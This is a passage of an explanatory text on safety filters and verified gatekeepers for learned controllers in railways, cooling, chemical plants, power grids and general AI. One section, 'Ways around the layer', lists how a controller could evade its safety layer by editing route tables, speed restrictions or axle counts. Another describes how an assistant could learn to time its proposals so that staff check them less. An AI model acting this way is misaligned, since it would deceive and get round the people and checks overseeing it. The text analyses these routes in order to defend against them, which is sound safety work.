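In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a controller without a safety filter to fly a small drone along a path, then flew the drone with a filter added. The controller kept issuing commands that the filter had to change, and the drone followed the path badly. One common result of adding a filter after training is chattering, in which the controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back. A train under such a controller might alternate between power and brakes every second.

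Training with the filter gave smoother flight and prevented violations during training. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a controller may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting each other, while a filter corrected every unsafe command. Robots trained this way with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98% of test runs when the filter was removed.

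The team gives two reasons, both illustrated by the braking train from the earlier example. First, at 690 m from the limit, a shield that replaces acceleration with coasting gives both commands the same effect. The learning algorithm therefore receives no penalty for acceleration, and it may assign the command a high value because acceleration was rewarded on open track. Without the shield, the same command leaves the train unable to stop in time. Second, the shield keeps the train out of dangerous situations throughout training, so the controller is not trained to escape from them.

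A controller at the junction could likewise keep requesting R2 while R1 holds J, because a refused request costs it nothing.

The dependence matters little if the same layer always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the best case for accepting it. The paper proves that training under a filter does not reduce performance in the long run, provided that the filter is permissive enough, and its experiments on simulated tasks support this result. In one task, two different filters gave nearly the same score, while a method that builds safety into the learning objective scored much lower after the same amount of training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps one filter in place for both training and use, and its robots learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

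Interlockings sometimes break down, and staff then authorise trains to pass red signals. If the controller stayed in charge during a breakdown, the conflicting requests it regularly sends would immediately become dangerous. Staff should therefore disconnect the controller whenever the interlocking is not fully working, even though they must then manage the traffic themselves at an especially difficult time.

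### Limits on refused requests

Collision counts do not show how much a controller depends on its safety layer. While the layer works, a controller that needs it every minute has no more collisions than one that needs it once a year. An operator therefore has to count the layer's refusals and corrections as well.

Designers can make the controller pay for each one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the controller's score:

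> penalty = α × (proposed command − corrected command)²

If a train's controller proposes acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the filter allows only coasting, the penalty is 0.25α. In their experiments, a penalty that grew in this way with the size of the correction gave the best results. For a route request, which the interlocking either grants or discards, the penalty would be fixed. A low α has little effect, and a high one may make the controller overcautious. Even a well-chosen α does not guarantee that the trained controller will never propose something unsafe.

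A railway could also set a hard limit, such as ten refusals an hour, after which staff take over. But refusals may rise during a disruption simply because the controller's traffic data is out of date. A limit low enough to catch bad behaviour by the controller would therefore tend to hand control to staff when they are busiest.

A third method is to give the controller a list of only the requests that the interlocking would grant. Castagna and colleagues already block moves that are impossible at a train's current position. With such a list, refusals would almost disappear, and any that remained would be a useful sign that the list and the interlocking disagreed. But the controller would not learn which requests are dangerous, so it would depend completely on the list.

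Gadipudi and colleagues try to remove the controller's dependence on the filter. They train the controller only on commands that the filter let through and on invented near-collisions, each paired with the filter's answer. Robots that were trained this way and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without a filter. By the formula used earlier for obstacle detectors, this supports a collision rate below about 1 in 600 runs. That is a large improvement on 98%, but far from what a railway requires. In the hardest scenes, robots that received information about the whole scene still collided in 7% to 8% of runs.

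The team also proves how far an imperfect controller can stray. The filter lets a robot approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to the remaining margin. If the controller exceeds this speed by at most ν, and α is now the constant of proportionality, the robot can enter its safety margin by at most:

> ν / α

With ν = 0.05 m/s and α = 1 per second, that is 5 cm, however long the robot runs. A margin of 10 cm would be enough. The proof assumes robots can change their velocity instantly, so it does not apply to trains. For a railway, the training method is better suited to reducing the number of corrections than to replacing the layer.

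### Driving at the limit

The shield for the braking train assumes that the brakes can achieve 0.7 m/s². From 30 m/s, the train then needs 643 m. A human driver who has no wish to test the brakes might start 900 m before the limit, which leaves room for a rate as low as 0.5. A controller trained to save time would learn to wait until about 643 m, since the shield allows it. The difference appears only when the brakes are worse than the shield assumes:

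| Best braking rate available | Driver who brakes from 900 m | Controller that brakes from 643 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s² | Can stop 257 m before the limit | Stops at the limit |
| 0.6 m/s² | Can stop 150 m before the limit | Stops 107 m beyond it |
| 0.5 m/s² | Stops at the limit | Stops 257 m beyond it |

Suppose braking falls below 0.7 m/s² at one stop in a thousand and below 0.5 m/s² at one in a million. The controller would then overrun a thousand times as often as the driver, even though the train and the shield are the same.

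A good safety record under human drivers can hide this. A railway with a shield set to 0.7 may have had almost no overruns mainly because its drivers braked early, and that protection is lost when the drivers are replaced. Its engineers may still conclude from the record that 0.7 is cautious enough. To check, they would need to measure the brakes themselves in all weathers.

The remedy is to give the controller a stricter limit than the shield's. The controller might have to plan for a limit of 0.5 m/s², while the shield still intervenes at 0.7. The controller will probably operate at the stricter limit too, but that leaves a margin of 0.2 m/s². Simplex has the same kind of gap between operational and mishap states. The margin also makes the shield's interventions rare enough for staff to investigate each one.

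A train that starts braking 900 m from its stopping point at 0.5 m/s² takes 60 seconds to stop. One that stays at full speed until it is 643 m away and then brakes at 0.7 m/s² covers the same distance in 51.4 seconds. The margin therefore adds 8.6 seconds to each stop, or about a minute and a half to a journey with ten stops. This may be much of the time that the railway hoped to gain from the learned controller, and its managers will be tempted to reduce the margin after a few years without incident.

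Dispatchers also leave spare time between trains. Zieger and Richta note that on heavily used lines these buffers are often minimal, so delays pass from one train to the next. An optimiser can fill the remaining gaps and improve results on an ordinary day. If the breakdowns in its simulator are shorter or rarer than real ones, it will learn to leave too little time for recovery. Each train would still have its own locked route, but a single failed door could delay dozens of trains.

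### Ways around the layer

The premise that the controller has no other channel is easiest to defend for the systems built so far. Schneider and colleagues' controller can only command a train's speed and the points ahead of it. Castagna and colleagues' routing network can only choose the planned path, another path or a stop. More training would not let such a network edit a file, because it has no command to open one.

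The danger comes from connections that engineers add later for convenience. A dispatching program works better if it has up-to-date information on speed restrictions and closed tracks, and Trackopedia reports that ADA-PMB receives such data continuously. Reading the data is harmless in itself. Permission to change it would give an optimiser several ways to reduce delay:

| What the controller could change | What it would gain | Why the safety layer would not object |
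|---|---|---|
| The table of routes that exclude each other | Two trains could use J sooner | The interlocking would apply the altered table |
| A temporary speed restriction | Trains could run at 80 km/h instead of 30 | Train protection would enforce the higher limit |
| The count of axles in a section | No wait for staff after a miscount | The section would read as clear, even with a train in it |
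| The dates of a track closure | An extra track for diversions | The track would become available, perhaps with workers on it |

In each case the interlocking and train protection would work exactly as their designers proved, but with false data. If changing a database field reduced delay during training, training would reinforce that change.

The controller should therefore have no write access to any of these settings, and the restriction should be technical. For example, its input could come over a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Staff would then have to enter every change themselves, including urgent ones that a program could make in seconds. Engineers would also have to trace the indirect ways the controller could change a setting, such as through a maintenance program that reopens a track automatically when the dispatching program reports high demand.

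An instruction not to change the speed restrictions would be a poor substitute for a link that cannot carry such a change. This matters more for general-purpose AI agents, which can use many kinds of software, than for a network with two kinds of command.

New digital tools can also give an optimiser a way to instruct drivers. German signallers use written orders for several purposes, including permission to pass a signal at stop. According to DB InfraGO, staff sent 48.8% of written orders digitally in May 2026, which makes them faster and easier to trace. DB InfraGO lists this project separately from AI-based dispatching, and keeping the two separate is safer. If a dispatching program could send an order permitting a train to pass a signal at stop, or fill one in for a busy signaller to approve, it could bypass the interlocking.

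### Influence over staff

A controller without write access can still influence the people who have that access. A dispatcher and a signaller normally both judge each ADA-PMB recommendation, and the signaller checks that it is safe. On lines that no dispatcher supervises, the recommendation goes straight to the signaller. Staff first used it this way between Munich and Lindau in 2025. The interlocking still checks the resulting requests, so losing the dispatcher's check matters mainly for delay, unequal treatment and other harms that the interlocking's rules don't cover.

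Overrides are more serious. Suppose a learned assistant recommends that staff let a train pass S1 at red because track detection in J has probably failed. If it has been right hundreds of times, a tired signaller may agree without checking whether a train is standing in J. Staff around Frankfurt did not follow 30% of the merging recommendations, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests they were still exercising judgement. But those recommendations were only about which train should go first, and agreeing to a bad one would have caused delay rather than a collision.

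Training could make the problem worse if the score rewarded accepted recommendations. ADA-PMB shows staff how much time remains to carry out each recommendation. If people examine a proposal less carefully when only ten seconds remain, training could lead an assistant to make proposals late because they are accepted more often, even if the assistant has no representation of why. ADA-PMB does not have this incentive, because its solver minimises delay. Designers of learned assistants can avoid it by leaving acceptance out of the score.

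They can also bar the assistant from recommending overrides at all. The signaller would then get the reason for a red signal directly from the interlocking, and would confirm that J is clear without the assistant, for example by calling the driver of the last train. This slows recovery from a failed track circuit and leaves the hardest decisions to people who may rarely have to make them.

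## Does the pattern work outside the railway?

Railways are unusually easy to protect with a layer whose main power is to refuse. Four features make this possible, and other infrastructure may lack any of them:

1. Stopping is safe. The interlocking can discard every request, and trains that stand still rarely harm anyone.
2. Commands are few and discrete. The controller at the junction can request R1 or R2, and an engineer can check each request in every state.
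3. Engineers can write down the hazards. The rule against two trains in J fits on one line.
4. The safety layer alone controls the equipment. Only the interlocking has a connection to the motor at P.

Even railways fall short in places. Stopped trains sometimes have to move again without protection, and the dispatcher at Bad Aibling had a signal that bypassed the interlocking. Other systems compare with the railway like this:

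| | Safe when stopped | Few, discrete commands | Hazards can be written down | Layer alone controls the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway junction | Nearly always | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Data-centre cooling | No, but ordinary controls can take over | No, but each setting has limits | Yes | Yes |
| Process plant | Usually, at a high cost | Not for the controller, but yes for the shutdown system | Mostly | Yes, for the shutdown valves |
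| Power grid | No | No | Partly | No |
| General-purpose AI | Depends on who relies on it | No | Only narrow ones | No |

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave data-centre staff a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Staff found the advice useful but laborious to carry out, so DeepMind connected the program to the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

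1. The program collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards combinations that break the operators' limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

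If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also end AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then control the cooling. This is the Simplex design, with the old controls as the backup.

Switching the cooling off would be unsafe. In a hall with 2,000 m³ of air, servers that give off 1 MW of heat would warm the air by 10 °C in about 24 seconds if nothing else absorbed the heat. Metal, walls and cold water in the pipes slow the warming, but a program that takes readings every five minutes could still react too late to a sudden failure, so the local controls have to catch it.

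The limits also have to cover combinations of settings. Suppose the water that returns from the servers must stay below 30 °C, and the servers give off 1 MW:

| Water supplied at | Flow | Water returns at |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 20 kg/s | 27 °C |
| 20 °C | 40 kg/s | 26 °C |
| 20 °C | 20 kg/s | 32 °C |

A check that allowed any supply temperature up to 20 °C and any flow down to 20 kg/s would approve the last row. As with R1 and R2, each choice is safe by itself but the combination is not. An optimiser would tend to choose that combination because warmer water and slower pumps both save energy.

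Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was about 12% lower than in the past when the AI first took control, and about 30% lower nine months later. These savings apply to cooling, not to the data centre's total electricity use. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. But other conditions could have changed as the data grew, so their chart cannot rule out other causes. They also don't report how often the local check rejected a setting, which would show how much the controller relied on the check.

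DeepMind kept the controller within a narrow range, giving up some savings for safety, but planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A railway that trims its braking margin after a few good years would be making a similar decision. DeepMind and Google reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned control for industrial cooling.

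Data-centre cooling is the closest match to the railway among these cases, because a proven alternative can take over within seconds and the worst likely outcome is damaged or idle servers. Success there is modest evidence that the pattern would work in plants where a mistake could kill people.

### Shutdown systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have separated control from protection for decades. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. A plant that follows them typically has two systems:

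- The process control system adjusts valves, heaters and pumps to keep the plant at its targets. An optimiser can choose those targets.
- The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, computer and valves. It waits until a measurement crosses a limit and then shuts down part of the plant.

Suppose a reactor vessel runs at 8 bar and can withstand 12. The control system adjusts the flow of raw material through a pipe into the vessel. The safety system closes a separate valve on that pipe if its own gauge reaches 10 bar.

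Unlike an interlocking, which checks commands, this shutdown system measures only the pressure. A learned controller could send thousands of continuously varying settings without anyone having to analyse each one, so the second condition matters much less here than on the railway.

Engineers still have to know how fast the pressure can rise. If the worst case is 0.5 bar per second and the valve takes 3 seconds to close, the pressure peaks at 11.5 bar. If a learned controller found a combination of settings that raised the pressure by 1 bar per second, the peak would be 13 bar and the vessel could burst. The shutdown system would have acted at the right moment, but its design assumed a maximum rate of rise that held only for the old controller.

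For safety functions that rarely have to act, the process industry grades dependability by the probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 allows between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. A stuck valve then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is stuck about 1% of the time.

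If the pressure reaches 10 bar once in ten years, the plant can expect one accident in 1,000 years. If an optimiser pushes the pressure to 10 bar every week, a valve that sticks will almost always be needed before the next annual test. The plant can then expect an accident about once in 50 years, 20 times as often. The rate cannot rise much further because the valve sticks only once in 50 years, but a software fault would not limit the rate in this way.

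Stopping a plant is also expensive. Material can solidify in pipes, hot equipment can crack as it cools, and production may take days to resume. Restarting can be dangerous too. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while staff were restarting a unit. In some reactors the chemical reaction continues after the feed stops, so the shutdown system must add coolant or release pressure to reach a safe state.

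Engineers therefore try to avoid false alarms as well as missed ones. A common arrangement uses three sensors and shuts the plant down only if at least two raise an alarm. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years and staff fix the sensor within a day, two independent false alarms would overlap about once in 6,000 years. But each unnecessary shutdown gives managers a reason to raise a limit or disable a sensor, and a learned controller that ran close to the limits would cause more of these shutdowns.

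The safety system's independence also depends on its network connections. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers through the plant's network and tried to alter the controllers' program. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. An optimiser that needs data from the safety system should therefore receive it over a one-way link.

### Why disconnecting equipment can spread a failure

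A reactor's shutdown system can isolate the reactor, but a power grid has no such boundary. Two parallel lines might each carry 600 MW and have a capacity of 1,000 MW. If protection disconnects one, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, and its protection will soon disconnect it too. Grid operators therefore check whether the network would survive the loss of any single element. Mussi and colleagues list three kinds of limit that these checks must cover: line temperature, voltage and the stability of the whole system.

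On 28 April 2025, protective disconnections helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal within 90 seconds. It was the worst European blackout in over 20 years. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first in continental Europe in which disconnections cascaded as voltage rose.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for general readers. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth as magnetic and electric fields build up and collapse. It does no useful work, but it affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises it. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded line can produce it, so the voltage tends to rise when the flow through a line falls.

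Spanish wind and solar plants were absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage in two ways: it reduced the flow through the lines, and it removed a plant that had been holding the voltage down. The higher voltage then triggered protection at other plants. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Bialek give this sequence:

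| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and smaller ones disconnect | About 700 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
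| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | All |

A simplified example shows why the process accelerated. Suppose five plants disconnect at 421, 423, 425, 427 and 429 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. If the voltage drifts up to 421 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 424 kV. That disconnects the second plant, and the cascade continues until all five have disconnected and the voltage is 436 kV. If each disconnection added only 1 kV, the cascade would end after the first plant.

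High voltage can destroy equipment, so a plant has good reason to disconnect when its own voltage is too high. But many plants disconnected too early. Bialek notes that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below the permitted 435 kV until 12:33:18. When the Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on its 220 kV side, the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The Expert Panel, which investigated for ENTSO-E, found that protection settings at many plants broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some plants disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

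The settings were only part of the problem. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than required. Spain also has coils called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Portugal, where larger wind and solar plants help to control voltage, lost no generators until after 12:33:18.

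Some of the earlier rise in voltage came from a successful safety measure. In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines, reducing exports and disconnecting some shunt reactors, all of which raised the voltage. Bialek gives these measures a central role. ENTSO-E lists the resulting lower line loading among several causes and notes that the voltage stayed within its operating range. Either way, an independent layer designed to stop the swings would have allowed the same actions.

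The last automatic defence disconnected customers. This helps when there is too little generation, but here it reduced the load on the lines further and raised the voltage. Power Magazine reports that the scheme worked as designed. According to Bialek, the investigators found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. More heavy rotating machines, whose inertia steadies a grid's frequency, would not have prevented it either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the grid would have fallen out of step even with much more inertia.

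### A safety layer for learned grid control

The investigators did not list a learned controller among the causes. But a learned controller that managed many solar plants could create similar conditions while keeping each plant within its limits. ENTSO-E found that some plants changed their output so quickly that they affected voltage much as switching equipment on or off would. If a learned controller cut the output of 50 plants at once because the price had fallen, every plant could pass its local check while the regional voltage jumped.

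A shield for the whole grid would have to simulate each command and refuse it if the result could start a cascade. The simulation would need the real protection settings. In the example with five plants, a model that assumed they all disconnected at 435 kV would approve a command that raised the voltage to 421 kV. In Spain, the simulation would also have needed data on rooftop solar panels, which grid operators mostly could not monitor.

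Researchers already test simpler versions of the pattern in simulation. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, organised by the French grid operator RTE, learned controllers reroute power to prevent overloads. Successful entries often left the grid alone while its lines were lightly loaded. When a line neared its limit, a neural network proposed actions and the controller tried them in a simulator before choosing one. This removes many bad choices, but an action can pass a one-step simulation and still lead to trouble several steps later. The safe-set calculation for shields solves that problem, but only for models small enough for the set to be computed.

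Another method restricts the form of the neural network. For voltage control, designers can force the network to absorb more reactive power whenever the local voltage rises, while training determines how much more. They can then prove that the voltage settles, under suitable assumptions about the grid and with a limit on how sharply the response can change. The restriction would rule out the fixed-proportion rule used in Spain, under which a plant absorbed less reactive power when its output fell, even if the voltage was rising. The proof covers only voltage on the modelled network, not other ways a grid can fail.

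Mussi and colleagues describe a more cautious use, in which an AI assistant recommends actions to grid engineers, who today look for solutions by hand and test them in simulations. The researchers define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action takes. If connecting a shunt reactor by hand takes two minutes, an operator would have had to decide by 12:31:19 to finish before Spain fell out of step at 12:33:19. That was 41 seconds before the first losses in the table, so human approval could not have stopped this cascade once it had begun.

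The panel mostly recommends conventional automation: automatic switching of shunt reactors, plants that respond to voltage, and checks of protection settings after every unexpected disconnection. Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. These changes would also make the grid safer for a learned controller, but the grid would still have no safe state, because a blackout leaves hospitals on generators and traffic lights dark, and engineers need hours to restore supply.

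### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

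The warning is based on reliability, since a language model can invent a plausible reading or diagnosis, and an operator who trusts it may leave a plant in a dangerous condition. It is less clear whether the warning covers small predictive models, which CISA says some modern industrial controllers already use to detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. CISA also defines AI broadly enough to include fixed rules, and therefore some conventional shutdown systems, so the warning can hardly apply to everything it calls AI.

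For learned systems outside the safety function, CISA recommends limiting their active control without a person in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. It also warns that staff may lose the skills they will need if the AI fails.

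A learned optimiser above a conventional shutdown system fits this advice well. Human approval works for decisions that can wait minutes or hours, such as when to maintain a generator. It is much less useful for fast control, and CISA acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In such cases the plant needs an automatic limit that works without the AI, and staff who can investigate afterwards.

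### A verified gatekeeper for general AI

The most ambitious proposals would extend the pattern to AI systems that can write software, run laboratories or advise governments. In *Provably Safe Systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts, each with a counterpart at the junction:

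- A world model predicts what the AI's actions would do. At the junction, this is the table of steps.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. At the junction, this is the list of invariants.
- A verifier produces a proof or another checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the model. At the junction, a model checker or an induction proof does this.

The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. It planned to use AI to help people build the models and proofs, and a gatekeeper to let an AI act in a particular application only within verified limits. The intended applications included power grids and supply chains.

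The appeal is the same as with certified control of trains. If a superhuman AI submits a plan with a proof, people have to trust only the checker, the model and the specification.

Andrew Dickson disputes the last two in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs apply to symbols, and a physical system matches its symbolic model only approximately. Dickson's example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain faults but did not prove that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounted for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

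Dickson then considers a machine that makes DNA to order. A proof that no sequence could harm anyone would need a model of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The proof would also need detailed measurements of a real body as its starting state. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, makes much the same point about biology. The speaker supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

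One reply is that this is the wrong specification. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much closer to an interlocking, because the machine receives discrete orders, refusing one is safe, and the checker can have sole control of the equipment. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from its list, just as the invariant for J did not cover collisions from behind.

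Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He argues that engineering disciplines already have good models of materials, fluids and circuits, and that AI can make formal proofs much easier to produce. His forecast about proofs has held up well, as AI systems now solve difficult open problems in mathematics, often with a machine-checked proof. This weakens any objection about the effort of producing proofs, but not Dickson's objection about the model.

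Omohundro also describes a more limited aim than proving that a neural network always behaves well, which is to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. This is a promising use of proof because engineers control the design of what they are protecting. But an AI could act through unverified systems, and Omohundro accepts that an AI hiding in them could be a huge problem. Railways avoid this problem because a train needs rails, and the interlocking controls the points.

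A general-purpose AI also does badly on the other conditions. A reply of just 100 words or word fragments, each chosen from 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions. A gatekeeper might prove that an outgoing message does not contain a certain password, but proving that the message cannot harm any computer that receives it would require a model of all those computers, including faults their owners have not found. Some harms, such as misleading someone with a true statement, have no agreed definition to put in the specification.

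In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes putting the burden of proof on developers by making artificial general intelligence illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compares this with the rules for selling medicines. He also gives a small example of how a proof might start. A tool analyses a neural network that has learned to add numbers and writes ordinary code for the same task, then a verifier proves the code correct for all numbers. Addition is easy to specify, though. For an AI that gives advice or runs experiments, a legal requirement for complete proof would currently amount to a ban. A quantitative bound would be closer to a railway's tolerable hazard rate, and regulators would have to decide which harms to count and what evidence could support the bound.
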